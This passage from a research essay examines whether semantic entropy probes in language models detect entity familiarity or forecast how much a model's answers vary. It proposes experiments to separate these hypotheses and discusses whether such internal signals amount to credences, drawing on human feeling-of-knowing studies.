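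Suppose an unfamiliar name shifts the hidden state by 10 units along one direction, while a signal specific to the requested fact shifts it by 1 unit along another. The probe could change w·h by 2 with a weight of 0.2 on the familiarity direction, at a penalty of 0.02, or with a weight of 2 on the specific one, at a penalty of 2. Nobody has measured the real shifts. With 2,000 training questions, even a penalty of 2 is small, so training would still use the specific signal if it predicted entropy much better. Training therefore favours familiarity only when the other signals are weak or hard to extract.

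If the mechanism proposed by Cheang and colleagues is right, familiarity, unlike prompt length, is one of the causes of agreement between answers, so calling it a shortcut would not be quite accurate. But a probe that relied on familiarity would still give the same score to the facts a model knows best about a person and the facts it knows least.

### How high an AUROC could familiarity produce?

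Take 1,000 questions, half of them about familiar entities and half about unfamiliar ones. Suppose that 20% of the familiar half and 80% of the unfamiliar half have high semantic entropy:

| Entity | High entropy | Low entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 100 | 400 |
| Unfamiliar | 400 | 100 |

A probe gives every unfamiliar entity the score 1 and every familiar one the score 0. There are 500 × 500 = 250,000 pairs of one high-entropy and one low-entropy question. The probe ranks a pair correctly if the high-entropy question is about an unfamiliar entity and the low-entropy one about a familiar entity, which is true of 400 × 400 = 160,000 pairs. It gets the 100 × 100 = 10,000 opposite pairs wrong. The other 80,000 pairs are ties, which count as half, so

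AUROC = (160,000 + 40,000) / 250,000 = 0.80

Within each half, familiar or unfamiliar, the probe gives every question the same score, so its AUROC is 0.50. It cannot predict which questions about Napoleon the model will answer consistently, yet its overall AUROC of 0.80 would look like an ordinary success. Kossen and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.7 to 0.95 at the end of short answers and slightly lower ones before them.

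The overall figure also changes little when a probe learns something about the particular question. Suppose the probe still ranks every unfamiliar entity above every familiar one, but orders the tied pairs correctly 70% of the time. The AUROC within each half rises from 0.50 to 0.70, while the overall AUROC rises only from 0.80 to 0.86. A researcher who saw only the overall figures could easily conclude that the two probes are nearly the same.

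How well familiarity alone can predict high entropy depends on how closely the two are linked. When familiar and unfamiliar entities each account for half the questions, and their shares of high-entropy questions add up to 100% as in this example, the AUROC is 1 minus the share among familiar entities. Shares of 35% and 65% would therefore give only 0.65. Finer degrees of familiarity help a little. With ten equal groups whose shares of high-entropy questions rise in even steps from 5% to 95%, scoring questions by group alone gives 0.83. An AUROC near 0.95 would need a much closer link than any of these, so familiarity alone is unlikely to explain the best results.

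### Evidence against it

Kossen and colleagues found that adding a passage containing the answer lowered their probe's score, even though the entity stayed the same. But the passage also changed the prompt, and they applied the probe at the end of the answer.

In Brzezinka's study, the largest Bielik model's answers varied less for invented athletes than for obscure real ones, so less familiar names don't always produce higher entropy. A probe that responded to familiarity should predict at least as much entropy for the invented athletes as for the obscure ones, while a probe that accurately predicted entropy should predict less. Brzezinka trained no semantic entropy probe, so the study doesn't show which signal one would track. With the published code and sampled answers, someone could train a probe on ordinary questions and test it on these names without sampling new answers about them.

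There is also indirect evidence that such probes use the kind of question being asked. Lu and colleagues found that even among invented names, which are all unfamiliar, the fact requested strongly affected how often a model declined to answer. Agreement between answers should then also vary with the fact requested, so a probe at the end of the prompt could reduce its training error by using information about which fact was requested. The yes-no questions in BioASQ probably led the probes for Llama 2 7B to use the kind of question in this way.

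This makes it doubtful that a probe uses only familiarity, but it doesn't show that the probe predicts the answers to a particular question. Seo and colleagues came closest to measuring how much such general cues can contribute. Their small text encoder predicted from the question alone whether Llama 3 8B would be right, with AUROCs from 0.67 to 0.83 across six question sets. Nobody seems to have repeated this with semantic entropy as the label. Even if someone did, a high score would not distinguish between the hypotheses, because the encoder may detect famous names as well as kinds of question.

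*The Detectability Gap* (2026) provides a weaker reason for doubt. It tests whether an entity's popularity predicts which hallucinations about PopQA questions stay highly consistent. If familiarity largely determined agreement, popular entities should account for many of the consistent errors. Popularity predicted these errors with an AUROC of only 0.41, below chance. However, the study used models that produce text by repeated denoising, and popularity is only a rough stand-in for what a model recognises.

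On this evidence, semantic entropy probes are unlikely to respond only to familiarity, but it is still quite possible that they get most of their AUROC from familiarity and a little more from the form of the question.

### Why confident errors decide nothing

Pre-answer signals do badly on entity-driven errors, such as a model's repeated claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. This isn't necessarily evidence for the familiarity hypothesis, even though a familiarity signal would miss the error because the name is familiar.

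But if the model always gives the same wrong answer, its semantic entropy is zero, so a perfect predictor of semantic entropy would give this question a low score, as a familiarity probe would. The same is true of the common misconceptions tested in *The Confidence Manifold* and of the zero-entropy errors that Phillips and colleagues found in Qwen3 4B.

The informative questions are those where familiarity and entropy disagree. In some, the entity is familiar but the model gives scattered answers, as when it recognises an actor but has to guess the name of the actor's mother. In others, the entity is unfamiliar but the model gives the same answer every time, because it either falls back on a stock guess or always declines. Together, the two kinds make up 200 of the 1,000 questions in the worked example, and the familiarity probe misclassifies all of them.

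Researchers already have many suitable questions about familiar entities, because Llama made many detached errors even about the most popular people that Cheang and colleagues studied. These errors tend to come with spread-out probabilities, so sampling should confirm that many of these questions have high entropy. If a semantic entropy probe scored those questions no higher than the ones Llama answered correctly, that would be strong evidence for the familiarity hypothesis.

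### Has anyone tested it directly?

No published study appears to have tested whether a semantic entropy probe still works when familiarity is held constant. Seo and colleagues controlled for information in the question, but they predicted correctness rather than semantic entropy. Brzezinka measured familiarity and semantic entropy for the same entities but did not train a probe to predict the entropy.

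*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) uses semantic entropy to label questions that a model answers after a web search, and tests whether the model's hidden states contain that uncertainty. The paper acknowledges that the signal may also reflect how much the search found, whether the results conflicted and how sensitive the model was to them, so here too it is unclear what a successful probe has detected. The study provides little evidence about pre-answer probes, because its hidden states are taken while the model writes its answer, after it has read the search results.

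### Tests that would decide between the hypotheses

For most of these tests, researchers should train the probe on an ordinary mixture of questions, leave it unchanged, and apply it to new questions that they have designed to separate the hypotheses. If they trained it on the new questions instead, they would learn what a probe can extract from the hidden states, rather than what existing probes rely on. The AUROCs below are for predicting semantic entropy:

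| Test | Mostly familiarity | Mostly kind of question | Forecast of this question's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several facts about one entity | about 0.5 | above 0.5, but the same order of facts for every entity | above 0.5, with an order that changes between entities |
| Equally familiar entities, same fact | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| Regression of the score on familiarity and measured entropy | familiarity gets most of the weight | neither gets much weight once the regression includes the kind of question | entropy gets most of the weight |
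| Retraining without the familiarity directions | large fall | small fall | small fall |
| Questions that name no entity | about 0.5 | above 0.5 if the kinds vary | above 0.5 |

Most of these tests need a measure of familiarity that does not depend on the fact requested. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* uses one open-ended question per entity, because a model that recognises someone through one fact would score zero if asked about another. A judge gives credit only for specific facts, not for a generic biography. Researchers could also apply a familiarity probe at the last token of the name, before the prompt mentions the fact, so that the score can't contain information about the question.

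They would also need to know the highest possible AUROC. Ten sampled answers give only an estimate of semantic entropy, and among similar questions much of the measured difference may be chance. Sampling a second set of ten answers to each question would show how well one measurement predicts the other. If one measurement predicted the other with an AUROC of only 0.65, a probe's 0.60 would be a good result.

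#### Several facts about one entity

Suppose that a model's answers have these semantic entropies for two musicians:

| Musician | Record label | Spouse |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.3 |

The model apparently knows A's label and B's spouse. A probe that combined familiarity with the kind of question could score A above B, or all spouse questions above all label questions. It could not reproduce this crossover. If its score (measured as w·h + b, before conversion to a probability) is one number for the musician plus one for the fact, then

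score(A, label) + score(B, spouse) = score(A, spouse) + score(B, label)

The entropies add up to 0.5 on the left and 3.1 on the right. A probe that forecast the answers would give the right-hand pair a clearly higher total. With several hundred musicians, researchers could subtract each musician's average and each fact's average from both the scores and the entropies, then test whether the remainders are correlated. If the probe reads only familiarity and the kind of question, there should be no correlation, unless their effects combine in a more complicated way than addition.

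The choice of facts matters because a model can guess some of them consistently. A profession, for example, is easy to guess because there are few professions and a model can fall back on a common one. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) uses an earlier classification of 24 relations by whether they have many possible answers and whether the question is well defined. Four relations met both requirements: a product's manufacturer, a musician's label, a book's author and a person's spouse. Only two of these apply to a musician, so a good test would need a longer list of facts.

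#### Equally familiar entities

This test keeps the type of fact fixed and changes the entity. Researchers might ask a model for the birthplaces of several hundred people who are equally familiar to it, then check whether the probe gives higher scores to people for whom the model's answers vary more.

Matching people by Wikipedia page views would not be enough, because Mozafari and colleagues found that page views are almost useless for ranking rare names by how often they occur in training text. If the probe still worked among people with equal page views, it might be detecting differences in familiarity that page views miss. Matching by a familiarity score, or by training counts in a model whose training text is public, would reduce this problem. If the probe still worked after careful matching, that would count strongly against the familiarity hypothesis, and the kind of question could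 not explain the result.

#### A regression with familiarity and entropy

Instead of matching entities, researchers can estimate

score = β₀ + β₁ · unfamiliarity + β₂ · measured entropy + error

and add terms for the kind of question. Brzezinka used a similar analysis to predict a model's errors, but here the probe's own score would be the outcome.

Measurement error can make this test misleading. Suppose a probe tracks true semantic entropy perfectly, unfamiliarity correlates with true entropy at 0.7, and 80% of the variance in measured entropy is real. With all variables standardized, the regression gives measured entropy a weight of 0.75 and unfamiliarity a weight of 0.23, even though the probe reflects familiarity only through its link with entropy. Unfamiliarity gets some weight because it helps correct for noise in measured entropy.

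Noise in the familiarity score can instead make a familiarity probe look as if it predicts entropy. Sampling more answers would reduce the noise in the entropy estimate, and using several independent measures of familiarity would do the same for the familiarity score. A weight near zero on either variable would be more convincing than a comparison of two moderate weights.

#### Removing familiarity and retraining the probe

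If d is a familiarity direction of length 1, then

h_new = h − (h·d) d

removes the hidden state's component along it. Researchers could do this for every question, train a new semantic entropy probe on the altered states and see how far its AUROC falls. They should also apply the original probe to the altered states. A fall there shows that the original probe relied on the direction, while the retrained probe shows whether enough other information remains.

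In Gemma-4 12B, Brzezinka found a familiarity direction that depended little on which athletes were used to compute it. A direction computed from some of the athletes separated familiar from unfamiliar ones among the rest with an AUROC of 0.800, compared with 0.802 when the same athletes were used to compute and test it. Removing this direction alone is unlikely to be enough, because a new probe could recover familiarity from other parts of the hidden state. Researchers would have to keep removing directions until a familiarity probe did no better than chance. They would also need to use several wordings, because some of Brzezinka's probes transferred badly from "what is" to "who is".

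The procedure can also remove too much. Because answers about famous entities usually vary less, the difference between the average hidden states for famous and obscure entities may include information about entropy itself. To limit this problem, researchers could estimate the directions from famous and obscure entities whose questions have the same semantic entropy. They could also remove an equal number of random directions for comparison. If the probe still predicted semantic entropy about as well after a thorough removal, familiarity could not be its main source of information. A large drop in performance would be harder to interpret, since the removal might also have erased the information about entropy.

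#### Questions that name no entity

Arithmetic problems and questions about everyday facts can have high or low semantic entropy without mentioning a person, place or work. A probe that depended on entity familiarity should fail to predict semantic entropy on these questions, so accurate predictions would be good evidence that the probe uses something else.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues learned a direction for correctness from trivia questions, and it also predicted errors in simple arithmetic. Entity familiarity cannot explain the arithmetic result, although the size of the numbers might. A semantic entropy probe could pass the same test for a similarly simple reason, so the test problems would have to be similar in length and difficulty.

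Failure on questions without names would be weaker evidence than success, because a probe trained on questions full of names may not transfer to them, whatever it detects. Questions without names can also vary in familiarity. A question about an obscure chemical process, for example, may use a term that the model has rarely seen, and a probe could respond to that term much as it would to an unfamiliar name.

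## Could such a signal be a degree of belief in a particular proposition?

If a semantic entropy probe passed every test that distinguishes forecasting the model's answers from detecting familiarity, it would predict how much the model's answers to a particular question vary. That prediction is not yet a credence, which is a degree of belief in one of those answers.

### What a credence requires

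A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, which is something that can be true or false, such as "Barack Obama was born in Chicago". Neither the name "Barack Obama" nor the question "Where was Barack Obama born?" is a proposition.

A degree of belief in a proposition should respond to evidence about that proposition. On the standard Bayesian account, someone who learns E should replace their credence P(A) with P(A | E), their earlier credence in A assuming E is true. If a prompt includes Obama's birth certificate from Honolulu, a model's credence that he was born in Chicago should fall, even though the prompt has added information about him.

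Credences should also be consistent with each other. P(A) and P(not A) should add up to 1, and because Obama was born in only one city, the credences that he was born in Chicago, in Honolulu and in each other city cannot add up to more than 1. Finally, a credence should affect what the believer says and does.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for a belief-like state inside a language model: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy means that the state mostly marks true claims as true on questions the model should be able to answer. Otherwise the supposed beliefs could not help explain the model's success. Uniformity means that one decoding method works across subjects, such as cities and numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a model's beliefs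 should change with new evidence, because researchers do not yet have good ways to measure such changes.

They argue that accuracy alone is not enough. In earlier work, they retested a probe that other researchers had trained to separate true statements from false ones. Its accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Coherence is not enough either, since a state that tracked what most Westerners believe could be about as coherent as one that tracked truth. To test whether a model uses such a state, they suggest pushing the hidden state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model then recommends a newspaper for a walk in the rain, it was probably using that state as a belief.

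### Do language models have credences at all?

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, consider it plausible that models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive. They also doubt that the usual measurements would detect them. One such measurement equates the credence in an answer with its share of the sampled answers. But that share depends on the temperature T, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. If x_k is the model's raw score for token k, then

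p_k = e^(x_k/T) / Σ e^(x_i/T)

If three one-token answers have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a sampling temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes them to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. But changing a sampling setting presumably can't strengthen a model's belief. Keeling and Street allow that the temperature used in training, typically 1, may be the natural choice, but they see no established reason why the probabilities at that temperature should match the model's credences.

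The probability of "Yes" in reply to "Was Obama born in Chicago?" has other problems. It is the probability of a token rather than a proposition, and it can change when someone rewords the question. It is also unclear how to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably".

Another philosophical tradition does not look for an inner state. It holds that a system has beliefs if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this on 500 cases in each of three areas, one of which was whether a patient has chronic kidney disease. They gave each model 16 different prompts per case, including requests for a probability, decisions and bets. They then assumed that a single number z between 0 and 1 lay behind all 16 responses. For a yes-or-no decision j,

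logit Pr(yes to j) = a_j + b_j · logit(z)

where logit(z) = ln(z / (1 − z)), and a_j and b_j are constants fitted for that decision. For the most capable models, a z inferred from some of the responses ranked cases on the others correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable. A second number per case brought no detectable improvement.

This is good evidence that credence is a useful concept for describing capable models when the prompt states the proposition. It doesn't show that any hidden state carries the credence, since z comes entirely from the models' responses.

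The evidence on coherence is mixed. According to *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), larger models pass consistency checks on their beliefs more often. But *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports little exact probabilistic coherence, and *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites work in which models' reported credences broke basic axioms of probability. People's credences break these axioms too, so perfect coherence would be too strict a test.

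### Why neither signal is about an answer

Entity familiarity is a property of an entity, such as Obama, not of a claim about his birthplace. Semantic entropy is a property of a whole set of answers. If three cities have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.90 whichever share Chicago has, so it does not show whether the model favours Chicago or almost rules it out. The entropy can also change while Chicago's share stays at 0.6. It is 0.67 if all the other answers are Honolulu, and 1.23 if they are divided equally among four other cities.

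Low entropy does imply that the most common answer has a large share, because that share must be at least e^(−SE). At an entropy of 0.1, it is at least 0.90. If the model then answers "Chicago", we can infer that it strongly favours Chicago. But we learn which city it favours from the answer, not from the entropy.

### Evidence for confidence, or confidence in something else?

The model may use these signals as evidence when it forms its confidence, but evidence for a belief is not the belief itself. A person who recognises a name has some reason to trust the answer that comes to mind, and the "known answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku may work in a similar way. To have a degree of belief in a particular answer, the model would still need another state that combined familiarity with whatever favours Chicago over Honolulu.

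A better defence is that the signal measures confidence in a different proposition, "I know the answer to this question". This is what P(IK) estimates, and low semantic entropy fits it fairly well. Suppose a model's credences match its answer shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. To be coherent, it should then give its next sampled answer a chance of being right of

0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46

because a city contributes only if the model names it and it is also the right one. This sum, like the entropy, is the same whichever city has which share, and it generally falls as the answers spread out.

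Confident errors are compatible with the signal being a degree of belief. A model that always answers "Chicago" may have a high but mistaken credence that it knows the answer.

Familiarity fits this proposition less well, because the model can recognise LeBron James without having learned who taught him in first grade. At most it could be confidence in a vaguer proposition, such as "I know a fair amount about this person". Either signal would count as a degree of belief only if the model also used it, and Che and Li found little sign that Gemma 2 ordinarily relies on individual entity latents.

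### The human feeling of knowing

Psychologists have studied a similar kind of confidence in people. In 1965 Joseph Hart asked people general-knowledge questions and, when they could not recall an answer, had them judge whether they would recognise it. These judgements, called feelings of knowing, predicted their answers on a later multiple-choice test better than chance. Psychologists have since disagreed about what produces them.

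Lynne Reder and Janet Metcalfe argued that the feeling of knowing rests on familiarity with the cue, meaning the words of the question. In *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?* (1992), Reder and Frank Ritter gave people arithmetic problems, some of them many times. For each problem, people had under a second to decide whether to recall the answer or calculate it. When a problem combined numbers they had often seen together with a different operation, people still tended to choose recall, although they had never learned the answer.

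In *The Cue-Familiarity Heuristic in Metacognition* (1993), Metcalfe, Bennett Schwartz and Steve Joaquim used pairs of words in which some cue words appeared twice, either with the same partner or with a new one. Repeating the whole pair helped people recall the partner, but repeating the cue with a new partner did not. The feeling of knowing was stronger for repeated cues in both cases, so it tracked familiarity with the cue rather than memory for the partner.

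In *How Do We Know That We Know?* (1993), Asher Koriat proposed that the basis is instead how much comes to mind, correct or not, when a person searches for the answer. He had people memorise short strings of letters, report the letters they could remember and rate their chance of recognising the whole string. Ratings rose with the number of letters reported, including wrong ones. Cue familiarity cannot easily explain this result, because there was no question whose wording could be more or less familiar. The ratings still predicted recognition, because most of the letters people reported were correct.

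Koriat and Ravit Levy-Sadot varied both factors in a 2001 study. They found that how much came to mind mattered mainly when the cue was familiar. In their account, familiarity acts first and determines whether a person searches memory at all.

Entity familiarity in a model resembles cue familiarity in people. Semantic entropy is not a good counterpart to the measure in Koriat's 1993 account of the feeling of knowing, because several rival answers would strengthen that feeling but raise a model's entropy, which indicates more uncertainty. Koriat's later work on confidence in a chosen answer is a closer match, because it emphasises whether the considerations that come to mind agree.

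The comparison has other limits. Hart's participants made their judgements after failing to recall the answer, while a pre-answer signal exists before the model has attempted one. A feeling of knowing is the person's own judgement, whereas a researcher calculates a probe's score, and the model may never use it. Metcalfe's experiment changed familiarity without adding knowledge of the answer, but most work on models compares famous names with obscure ones, which differ both in familiarity and in how much the model knows about them.

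### Predicting the probability of one meaning

A signal for a particular answer would have to give Chicago and Honolulu different values. The predictor in *Beyond Tokens* can do this in principle. For each prompt, *Beyond Tokens* samples many continuations and groups them by meaning, as for semantic entropy. It then labels each continuation with its group's share of the samples, instead of computing one entropy for the whole set. A small neural network learns to predict that share from hidden states. With shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the network should output 0.6 for any sentence that means Chicago and 0.3 for any that means Honolulu.

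However, the network uses hidden states averaged over all the tokens of a sentence that has already been written, so it supplies no signal before the answer. Moreover, it predicts how likely the model is to express a meaning, not how likely the model takes that meaning to be true. Even in the mathematical reasoning for which the developers built it, a step such as "Let us try a different method" may be very probable without being a claim that anyone could believe.

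Phillips and colleagues trained a network to predict a whole distribution of answers before the language model starts to answer, and it can score any proposed answer. But its scores barely separated right answers from wrong ones, so for now it is only a weak candidate for an answer-specific signal at the pre-answer position.

### Confidence in multiple-choice options

Multiple-choice questions list the possible answers in the prompt, so signals about particular answers can arise before the model replies. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) used school science questions to train linear probes on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. At the line break after each option, the probes predicted whether the model would choose that option. In the middle and late layers, the same probes ranked the options perfectly on a simple task of copying a colour named in the prompt.

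A second kind of probe predicted which of the four options the model would choose. It succeeded at the line break after the last option, before the word "Answer". When Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters A to D without moving the option texts, the hidden state there still indicated the position of the chosen text. The letter the model would output became decodable only later, close to the reply.

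These signals concern particular answers and exist before the reply, but the ones at the line breaks may not be credences. The hidden state at the line break after option A cannot depend on options B to D, which come later in the prompt. The signal there therefore stays the same when a better option follows, whereas a coherent credence in A would fall. Any comparison of all four options has to happen at a later position.

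The other reason comes from interventions. Wong and colleagues copied a hidden state's value along the probe direction from one version of a prompt into another. When they matched options by letter, this restored 75% to 87% of the original answer's advantage in Llama and 38% to 45% in Qwen. When they matched options by content, it restored almost nothing or reduced the advantage further. A belief that the object is white should stay with "white" whichever letter labels it. Changing the winning option's signal also had almost no effect right after the last option and a strong effect only at the final token before the reply.

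Confidence in the chosen option also appears at that final position. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave Gemma 3 27B hard factual questions with four options, such as who won a certain engineering award in 2010. Linear probes on the last prompt token explained 58% of the variation in the probability the model assigned to its chosen option, and 39% of the variation in the confidence it later stated in words. Probes at the end of the question, before the options, explained almost none of either.

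If the model's familiarity with the award largely determined its confidence, a probe at the end of the question should have picked up some of that confidence. But the wrong options also affect how easy a question is, and the model had not yet read the options at that point. One option for the award winner, for example, was "Golden Gate". The questions were also hard for the models available when the questions came out, so familiarity may not have varied much from one question to the next.

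The same study provides evidence that the model uses the signal. Kumaran and colleagues added a fifth option that let the model decline to answer, and steered it along the difference between its average hidden states on high-confidence and low-confidence questions. The model declined 66.5% of questions under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. The pushes were at most 6% of the hidden state's usual length, far smaller than those in the refusal experiments of Ferrando and colleagues.

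However, the researchers defined high confidence by how far the best real option was ahead of the option to decline, so the steering direction may partly represent a preference for declining. It also isn't about any particular answer, because it raises confidence in whichever option the model favours. If it is a degree of belief, the proposition believed would be "my choice is correct", which is close to "I know the answer".

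### Confidence after an answer is in the text

The clearest answer-specific signals come from the line break just after an answer. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B to answer trivia questions and then rate its confidence. Steering at that line break changed the rating, as did replacing the hidden state there with one from a question on which the model had been more or less confident. The same kinds of steering at the pre-answer position had no effect. Probes after the answer explained about 75% of the variation in the ratings, compared with about 20% for probes before it.

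The result shows that the rating depends mainly on information the model gathers from the answer. The pre-answer state may still have influenced which answer the model gave. In these experiments the answer was already fixed in the prompt, so an intervention before it could affect only the rating.

A follow-up, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, varied the proposed answer while keeping the question the same. For 1,929 trivia questions, the model had to judge its own answer and three wrong ones written by another model:

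| Proposed wrong answer | Accepted as correct | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 31% | 0.31 |
| Related but clearly wrong | 11% | 0.12 |
| From an unrelated subject | 2% | 0.06 |

Neither familiarity with the entity in the question nor the expected spread of answers can explain these differences, because both are the same in every row. A check that the answer is of the right type could explain why the model accepts few unrelated answers, but it explains less about plausible wrong answers. Among these, a probe at the line break predicted, with an AUROC of 0.98, which ones the model would accept.

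The signal also improves predictions that already use an estimate of whether the model knows the answer. For the model's own answers, Kumaran and colleagues measured this estimate, P(IK), as the share of 20 sampled answers that were right. To predict whether a second attempt would be correct, they combined P(IK) with the model's stated confidence, its verdict on its answer and the answer's probability. Adding the probe's score raised the AUROC from 0.915 to 0.934.

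They also point out that the probe's direction is almost perpendicular to that of a probe for P(IK), with a cosine of 0.007. This is weaker evidence, because unrelated directions in a space of 5,376 dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Two probes can also have correlated scores even when their weights are very different.

There is also some evidence that the model uses this signal. When the researchers scrambled the proposed answer, the model could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original hidden state only at the line break, in one middle layer, recovered about 74% of that ability. Removing the information only at the line break did not reduce the ability, apparently because the last token of the answer carries much the same information.

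The signal a model carries when asked to check a proposed answer comes closest to a credence, since it concerns one answer, varies by degree and can affect what the model does. It exists before the model replies "yes" or "no", but only because the proposed answer is already in the prompt. It is still uncertain whether the signal is coherent. A stricter test would present the model with both "Obama was born in Chicago" and "Obama was not born in Chicago", and check whether the signal for one falls as the signal for the other rises.
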